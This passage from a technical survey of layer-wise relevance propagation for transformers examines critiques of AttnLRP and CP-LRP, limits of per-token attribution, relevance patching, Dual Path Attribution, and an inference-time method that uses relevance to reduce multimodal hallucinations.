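You et al. suspect that the weaker agreement comes from the two softmax errors described earlier, structural bias (equal weights for equal scores) and linearisation error. For linearisation error, they argue that attention looks flat when scores are large but similar, and that the slope at that point is a poor guide to the large effect of removing a token. They observe flatter attention in several middle and later layers.

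A single head makes it possible to check the second explanation. If masking removes token $i$, the softmax divides its weight among the remaining tokens. With single-number values $v_i$ and output $O$, the output falls by

$$\text{LOO}_i = O - \frac{O - A_i v_i}{1 - A_i} = \frac{A_i\,(v_i - O)}{1 - A_i}.$$

The numerator equals the derivative of the output with respect to the token's attention score. When attention is spread evenly over many tokens, each $A_i$ is small and the derivative nearly equals the effect of removing the token. When one token has nearly all the weight, the derivative is a misleading estimate of that effect. AttnLRP also multiplies the derivative by the attention score, a factor that is not in the formula and whose zero point is arbitrary.

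In the two-token head used earlier, with values 3 and 1 and an output of 2.762, masking the first token lowers the output by 1.762, and masking the second raises it by 0.238. CP-LRP gives the two tokens 2.642 and 0.119, and AttnLRP gives them 1.426 and 0.060 through their keys and values. Both methods give the second token a positive score even though its presence lowers the output. Holding attention weights constant therefore does not approximate token removal in general, and the good result on SST must depend on the rest of the network.

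The comparison also changes two things at once. CP-LRP bypasses the softmax, and it gives the values all of the relevance instead of half. The second change shifts the balance between attention and the residual connections. You et al. present CP-LRP as a way to isolate the softmax's effect, though they note that the gap also includes the effect of how relevance is split at the product of attention weights and values. A version that held the weights constant and passed on only half the relevance would separate the two effects.

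BERT-base is the largest model in the study and has no gated MLPs. With LLaMA 2-7b on IMDB, AttnLRP had the larger perturbation gap, partly because of its gate rule. The limitations You et al. list include the small range of models and the unnatural inputs that masking creates.

### Rules that ignore the later layers

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) examines methods that replace the gradient with a custom backward rule, and shows a more basic problem with some LRP rules. The $z^+$ rule keeps only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one. In that limit, every starting vector gives the same heatmap, apart from its scale.

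Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60 per cent of its relevance to the unit below it and 40 per cent to the other. If all the relevance starts on the first unit, the split is 60 to 40 after one layer, 52 to 48 after two and 50.4 to 49.6 after three. If it starts on the second unit, these splits are reversed, so after a few layers the result is almost the same for either starting unit. The layers nearest the output, which decide the class, hardly affect the result.

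Sixt and colleagues tested this on two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with 200 pictures. They started the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and measured the cosine similarity between the results, which reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified rules. Heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in the same picture were almost identical.

The epsilon rule did not have this problem, because it keeps negative shares and equals Gradient×Input in these networks. The objection therefore does not apply directly to AttnLRP or CP-LRP in language models, where both use the epsilon rule in linear layers. It is more relevant to vision transformers, where the gamma rule moves towards the $z^+$ rule as $\gamma$ grows. The usual $\gamma$ of 0.05 keeps many negative shares, but the study did not test transformers. Repeating the random-vector test on a ViT would show how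 much the heatmaps still depend on the later blocks.

Using the epsilon rule near the output and a positive-only rule in the layers below is a partial remedy. Sixt and colleagues found that randomising the later layers then changed the heatmaps, but mostly in coarse brightness rather than detail. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that such heatmaps represent the input information a decision uses, not a score for each input. That would explain why they look sensible, but it means no longer claiming that each pixel's number is its share of the output.

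### Objections to Deep Taylor Decomposition

Sixt and Landgraf (2022) also criticise the framework behind many LRP rules, including AttnLRP's. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, they analyse it for ReLU networks, which are linear within small regions of their input space. A first-order Taylor expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. They prove that applying the expansion layer by layer does not enlarge these regions, even though the method was partly meant to avoid the difficulty of finding a nearby root.

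Their main result depends on whether the root point changes with the layer's input. If it stays constant when the input changes slightly, the procedure reduces to a form of Gradient×Input. If it moves with the input, its derivative enters the relevance formula, and a suitable choice of root point can produce any explanation, so the framework cannot justify one rule over another.

The usual shortcut computes relevance without checking where the root points lie. Sixt and Landgraf tested it on an untrained three-layer network with 1,000 random inputs. Under the gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$, only 38.7 per cent of the root points had the same gradient as the input, though all of them should. This is a counterexample, but one small random network gives little evidence of how large the error is in trained models.

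Arras and colleagues reported in 2022 that explanations based on the framework did not show the insensitivity found earlier. Sixt and Landgraf repeated part of that work on a model that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. The heatmaps did not visibly change when Sixt and Landgraf explained a wrong answer or asked the model a different question.

The proofs do not transfer directly to a softmax, because it has no linear regions. The underlying difficulty still applies, as the different reference points used for the softmax and normalisation rules show. The framework's derivations are best read as a source of candidate rules that need testing.

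*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) attempts to supply a firmer foundation by deriving the $z^+$ rule and a related one as the unique solution of an optimisation problem. The solution is the flow that conserves relevance and is closest to a reference flow taken from the network's forward activations. The minimum distance is zero, so the solution follows the reference proportions, and a different reference gives a different rule. The derivation also leaves the $z^+$ rule insensitive to later layers.

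### Limits on any score per token

Some failures affect every method that gives each input a single score. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) examines whether the scores of any group of inputs can add up to the change from deleting that group. This is impossible for a product. Deleting one, two or all three factors of 2·3·4 always lowers the product by 24, so each factor would need a score of 24, but the three scores would also need to add up to 24.

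The errors over the seven possible groups total 72 for the AttnLRP scores of 6, 6 and 12. The total is the same for any other non-negative scores that sum to 24, such as 12, 6 and 6 or 8, 8 and 8. Leave-one-out's scores of 24 each do worse, with a total of 120. Scores of 12 each give the lowest possible total, 48, but break conservation.

An invariant method therefore removes an arbitrary difference between the factors without making the scores more accurate on this test. *Sum-of-Parts* proves lower bounds on such errors for simple polynomials and conjectures that they grow exponentially with the number of inputs. It addresses this by scoring groups of inputs, so the three factors could share a single score of 24.

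*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) reaches a related conclusion about Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. For sufficiently rich classes of models, scores from these methods are not guaranteed to beat random guessing at tasks such as identifying a feature the model should not rely on. To find out how a change to an input affects the output, a user has to make the change and run the model.

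### Canonisation and later responses

Canonisation rewrites a network into a standard equivalent form before LRP runs. Its established use is in convolutional networks with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales and shifts each signal by fixed amounts after training. Because a fixed rescaling is linear, canonisation can merge this layer into the preceding convolution by changing the convolution's weights and bias. Networks with and without the separate layer then get the same scores. Merging doesn't change the scores under the epsilon rule, but it does under rules such as gamma, which treat positive and negative contributions differently in each layer.

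LayerNorm does not allow the same step, because its denominator changes with every input. You and colleagues propose treating a larger attention block as one unit with its own rule, but they do not develop one. For linear attention, such a rule is easy to write down. Each output is a sum of triple products,

$$O_{jp} = \sum_i\sum_r Q_{jr}\,K_{ir}\,V_{ip},$$

so one can divide the relevance among these terms and give each factor a third. For 2·3·4, this gives 8 to each factor in either grouping. A softmax prevents this expansion, and no equally simple rule follows for standard attention.

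Two months after You and colleagues, Lee and Millan Arias took the opposite approach with DynamicLRP, which attaches rules to the smallest operations. This makes the scores depend more on how a programmer wrote the model. Their suggested rule for sums, which splits relevance by absolute value, has this dependence even without products. For 5 − 4 + 3 = 4 with relevance 4, adding the first two terms first gives the 5 a relevance of 0.56, but adding the last two first gives it 3.33. The epsilon rule gives it 5 in both cases.

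Other recent users of LRP choose rules by measurement. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) uses CP-LRP's attention rule on DINOv3, a vision transformer, because it conserved relevance much better than the uniform rule. This difference is expected when the softmax absorbs relevance, and it does not show that the scores are more faithful. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) masks genes in order of relevance and, for each of three architectures, keeps the combination of rules with the largest perturbation gap. LRP then beat the other explanation methods on all three, although selecting its rules with the same measure gave it an advantage.

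## Attribution of heads, neurons and circuits

The backward pass that scores a model's input tokens also scores every attention head and neuron it passes through. A head's relevance is the sum of the relevance scores of the numbers in its output. Adding scores from different layers would count the same relevance more than once, because it passes through one layer after another.

Researchers can test a unit's relevance score by switching the unit off or replacing its activation. This leaves the prompt unchanged, but the altered activations may be unlike any the model normally produces.

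### Ranking and pruning translation heads

In 2019, Voita and colleagues used LRP to rank the 48 encoder heads in each of their translation models. Many of the highly ranked heads had a recognisable function. Positional heads gave their largest attention weight to the same neighbouring position at least 90 per cent of the time, and syntactic heads linked words such as a verb and its subject. In the first layer, the head with by far the most relevance pointed to rare words. Its attention was unusually spread out, so ranking heads by how sharply they attend would have placed it much lower.

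To find out how many heads the models need, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates. On the English–Russian WMT data, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations, by 0.15 points. On film subtitles, removing 44 lowered it by 0.25 points. When they also pruned the decoder, the subtitle model scored 32.27 with 28 of its 144 heads, compared with 32.4 for the full model.

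These figures do not show how much removing the heads with the lowest relevance would harm performance, because the heads were selected during training, not by LRP. The remaining encoder weights could also adapt, and some functions moved to the surviving heads. The support for LRP is indirect, in that heads with recognisable functions were removed last and LRP had mostly ranked those heads highly.

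### The neurons behind "Arctic"

Each neuron in an MLP has its own output vector. When the neuron is active, the MLP adds this vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the token's vector. Comparing the output vector with the vocabulary therefore shows which words the neuron directly promotes.

Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to find the neurons in Phi-1.5 that contributed most to the logit for "Arctic" after the prompt "The ice bear lives in the". Neuron 3948 in layer 17 stood out. Its output vector promotes "freezing", "Arctic" and "skiing", and the Wikipedia sentences that activate it most are about cold. The researchers then ran AttnLRP starting from the neuron's activation, instead of a logit, to see which words in those sentences activated it.

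The model continued "Children love to eat sugar and" with "sweets", and the most relevant neuron was 5687 in layer 18. Achtibat and colleagues then switched off neuron 3948 and strongly amplified neuron 5687. Given "Ice bears live in the", the model continued with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying neuron 4104 in layer 17, which is associated with dryness, changed the answer to "desert".

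This shows that the neurons can change the output in the direction expected from their output vectors, but it is weaker evidence for the relevance scores. Strongly amplifying almost any neuron that promotes words for sweets should make the model more likely to output such words, and one could find such a neuron from the output vectors alone. Changing both neurons at once also hides how much the model depended on neuron 3948.

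A better test of the ranking would switch off the most relevant neurons on many prompts without amplifying others. It would then compare the drop in the logit with the drop after switching off random neurons or the most active ones.

### From activation patching to relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) combines LRP with activation patching, a standard way to test what an internal component does. Activation patching needs two prompts. The original might be "Then, Ben and Anna went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". In the patch prompt, the names swap roles, so the answer is "Ben".

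The researcher runs the model on the original prompt but replaces one component's activation with its activation from the patch prompt. If the logit of "Anna" exceeds that of "Ben" by 3 before the replacement and by 1 after it, the component's effect is −2. With $x$ for the original prompt, $x'$ for the patch prompt and $\mathcal L$ for the difference between the logits, the effect of component $n$ is

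$$c(n) = \mathcal L\big(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\big) - \mathcal L(x).$$

Every component needs its own forward pass, which is expensive in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient:

$$\hat c(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^\top\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial n}\Big|_{x}.$$

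Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with the LRP coefficient $\rho$, the number by which LRP multiplies an activation to obtain its relevance. Both methods require the same amount of compute. If the patch activation is zero, the RelP score is the negative of the component's ordinary relevance.

The rules that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list for transformers combine the two main LRP versions. They hold attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does, but split relevance equally at gates, as AttnLRP does. They also hold the normalisation denominator constant. The vector (3, 4) from earlier sections shows when this last rule helps. Let the metric be the first output of RMSNorm, and replace the whole vector:

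| Patch vector | True effect | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 4) | −1.70 | −1.09 | −1.70 |
| (6, 8) | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |

RelP is exact for the first patch because both vectors have the same length, so the denominator stays constant. The second patch only doubles the vector, which doesn't change RMSNorm's output, so the gradient is right and RelP is wrong. Prompts that differ only in the names they contain probably produce vectors of similar length, which would favour RelP.

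### How closely relevance patching matches the true effects

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts about giving, from the indirect object identification (IOI) task. They tested eight models: three sizes of GPT-2, two of Pythia, two of Qwen2, and Gemma2-2B. RelP's scores correlated better with the effects measured by activation patching than attribution patching's scores did, especially for MLP outputs and for the residual stream, the token vectors that pass from block to block. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 with RelP and 0.006 with attribution patching. The gains were smaller for attention outputs.

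Neel Nanda, a co-author of the paper who described attribution patching in 2022, said the method fails in the residual stream mainly because activations there are large and LayerNorm is nonlinear. Linear approximations can also be unstable at the first MLP in GPT-2 Small, which acts as an extension of the embedding.

A single wrong estimate can bring the correlation close to zero. Suppose four components have true effects of 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 and 4. A method that gets the first three exactly right but estimates 0.13 for the last has a correlation of only 0.08. Correlation also ignores scale, so a method that estimated every effect at half its true size would score 1.

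Like CP-LRP, RelP misses components that act only by changing where later heads attend, although activation patching would reveal their effect. The high correlation for GPT-2 Large shows that the scores can still be accurate overall despite this. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that more careful rules for attention could improve the results for attention outputs.

They also used RelP to find circuits, small sets of components that together produce a behaviour, for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The components were features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of units that are easier to interpret. The test keeps a circuit $C$ active and sets everything else to its average activation. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of performance it preserves:

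$$\frac{\mathcal L(C) - \mathcal L(\varnothing)}{\mathcal L(M) - \mathcal L(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component set to its average. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 ordinary neurons were needed to explain half of it.

RelP's feature circuits were about as faithful as those found with Integrated Gradients, which used 10 steps and so required considerably more computation. RelP did better on neuron circuits and on feature circuits without the attention and MLP error terms, which represent what the autoencoders fail to reconstruct.

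LRP scores can also guide pruning. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues that uses relevance this way to compress language models and find circuits.

### Dual Path Attribution

Dual Path Attribution (DPA), also known as Layer-wise Target Propagation, needs no patch prompt. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Path Attribution*, a paper on the ICML 2026 conference site, designed it for transformers with SwiGLU layers. It starts from the output vector of the target word and carries this vector backward through the blocks:

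$$t_{\text{mid}} = t^{(l+1)} + g_{\text{MLP}}\big(t^{(l+1)}\big),\qquad t^{(l)} = t_{\text{mid}} + g_{\text{att}}\big(t_{\text{mid}}\big).$$

Each $g$ is a linearised backward map through one part of the block. The score of a head or neuron is the dot product of its output with the target vector at that point.

The two paths in the name are the content and control paths described earlier. DPA follows each path while holding the other factors constant, then combines the results with weights that sum to one:

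$$g_{\text{MLP}} = \mu_{\text{signal}}\,g_{\text{signal}} + \mu_{\text{gate}}\,g_{\text{gate}},\qquad g_{\text{att}} = \mu_V\,g_V + \mu_Q\,g_Q + \mu_K\,g_K .$$

It treats RMSNorm, the SiLU and the softmax as AttnLRP does.

By default, the signal and the gate each get a weight of one half. In attention, the values get one half and the queries and keys get a quarter each. AttnLRP gets the same factors by halving relevance at products, so the two methods should produce the same scores apart from rounding and the effect of $\varepsilon$. For example, DPA also gives the query 0.105 in the earlier two-token head. The paper's results can therefore be read as an independent test of AttnLRP's rules.

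Jantsch and colleagues ranked all attention heads and MLP neurons together. They switched them all off, then restored the highest-ranked first and tracked the probability of the correct next token. The table gives the area under this curve, as a percentage of the full model's probability. "Facts" is Known 1000, a set of factual prompts, and "head activation" is a baseline that ranks heads by the size of their activations.

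| Model | Facts: head activation | Facts: attribution patching | Facts: DPA | IOI: head activation | IOI: attribution patching | IOI: DPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.4 | 81.4 | 123.5 | 93.1 | 84.4 | 86.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 92.6 | 120.8 | 136.5 | 91.4 | 76.3 | 127.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 92.6 | 107.7 | 143.8 | 94.7 | 104.5 | 172.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.1 | 42.0 | 105.2 | 83.1 | 32.3 | 54.9 |
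| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.3 | 51.7 | 187.6 | 78.5 | 54.1 | 126.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | 74.7 | 230.7 | 191.1 | 78.0 | 142.0 | 112.3 |

Scores can exceed 100 because the partly restored model can lack components that work against the correct answer. Methods that rank those components last therefore score higher.

DPA beat attribution patching on all five SwiGLU models, but the simple activation baseline did better than DPA on IOI in two of them. For Llama-3.1-8B, Jantsch and colleagues suggest that explaining a single logit misses components that help the right name by suppressing the wrong one. Starting the attribution from the difference between the two names' output vectors should capture that effect.

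Attribution patching did best on GPT-2 Large, although its correlation on that model was 0.006 in the RelP study. That correlation was for the outputs of whole MLPs, while this test ranks heads and single neurons. A linear approximation may work better for a small unit because switching it off changes the model less.

### A hidden comparison of LRP rules

Jantsch and colleagues repeated their test of path weights, described earlier for factual prompts, on IOI and IMDB with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some of their settings match the rules of existing LRP methods, although the paper does not label them that way. The scores below subtract the area under the curve when top-ranked units are removed from the area when they are restored, so higher is better:

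| Rules | IOI, heads and neurons | IMDB, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split throughout (AttnLRP) | 87.7 | 38.3 |
| Constant attention weights and gates (extended CP-LRP) | 30.0 | 27.4 |
| Constant attention weights, equal split at gates (RelP's rules) | 29.1 | 28.4 |
| AttnLRP's attention rule, with 80 per cent to the gate | 148.6 | 38.1 |

Holding attention weights constant made the ranking of heads and neurons much worse. This result supports passing relevance through the softmax, as AttnLRP does, at least for finding components. It does not directly contradict RelP's high correlations, because RelP multiplies its coefficients by the difference in activations between two prompts and was tested on different models.

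AttnLRP's equal split was not always best either. Giving the gate 80 per cent of the relevance raised the component score by about 61 points but barely changed the token score. In attention, every other tested split between the values and the queries and keys lowered the component score. This sweep covers one model, and all the paper's results come from single runs.

DPA takes about as much compute as LRP, since both need one forward and one backward pass. On Llama-3.1-8B, DPA took 129 seconds for SQuAD v2, compared with 5,371 seconds for activation patching. On the short factual prompts, DPA took 5 seconds and activation patching took 15. Peak memory on SQuAD was 17.5 GB for DPA and 15.6 GB for activation patching.

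### Correcting hallucinations during generation

Models that combine text with images or sound sometimes describe things that are not in the input. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, report that these errors tend to occur when text tokens receive most of the relevance and image or audio tokens receive little. Their method, LIME, uses AttnLRP to change this balance while the model generates text. It is unrelated to the older explanation method of the same name.

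For each new word, LIME computes the relevance $\Phi_i$ of every input token. It then adjusts the keys and values in all layers with a few gradient steps that reduce

$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}\log\frac{e^{\Phi_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\Phi_k/\tau}},$$

where $P$ is the set of image or audio tokens, $k$ runs over all input tokens, and $\tau$ is a temperature. A second term penalises changes to the model's next-word probabilities. LIME discards the adjustments after each word and never changes the model's weights. The gradient steps require second derivatives, because relevance itself already depends on derivatives of the model.

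Allouche and Keshet tested LIME on LLaVA-1.5-7B with POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. They also used CHAIR, which checks captions for objects that are not there. V-ITI and MemVR are earlier methods that change a model's internal activations during generation:

| Method | POPE accuracy ↑ | Captions with an invented object ↓ | Share of real objects mentioned ↑ |
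|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79.8% | 52.0% | 75.2% |
| MemVR | 86.9% | 46.6% | 80.8% |
| V-ITI | 87.0% | 46.1% | 80.4% |
| LIME | 87.9% | 42.7% | 72.0% |

LIME improved POPE accuracy by 8.1 percentage points over the unmodified model, but by only 0.9 over V-ITI. It produced the fewest captions with invented objects. It also mentioned fewer of the objects that were there, so more cautious captioning may explain some of the improvement.

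That trade-off did not appear on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, where the share of captions with invented objects fell from 25.6 to 21.2 per cent and the share of real objects mentioned rose from 55.1 to 56.5 per cent. On Qwen-VL-Chat, V-ITI produced slightly fewer captions with invented objects than LIME (44.2 against 44.5 per cent).

The loss is lower when relevance is spread evenly over the whole image. For two image tokens, it is 0.80 if their shares are 0.45 each and 1.58 if they are 0.85 and 0.05. Allouche and Keshet nevertheless found that relevance became concentrated on the parts of the image that the question was about. They attribute this to the model's sensitivities, which determine where the adjustments have an effect.

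These benchmark results show that the adjustments reduce hallucinations. They are weaker evidence that the relevance scores are accurate, because any change that makes the model rely more on the image might have a similar effect. Running the same optimisation with Gradient×Input instead of AttnLRP would show how much the choice of attribution method matters.
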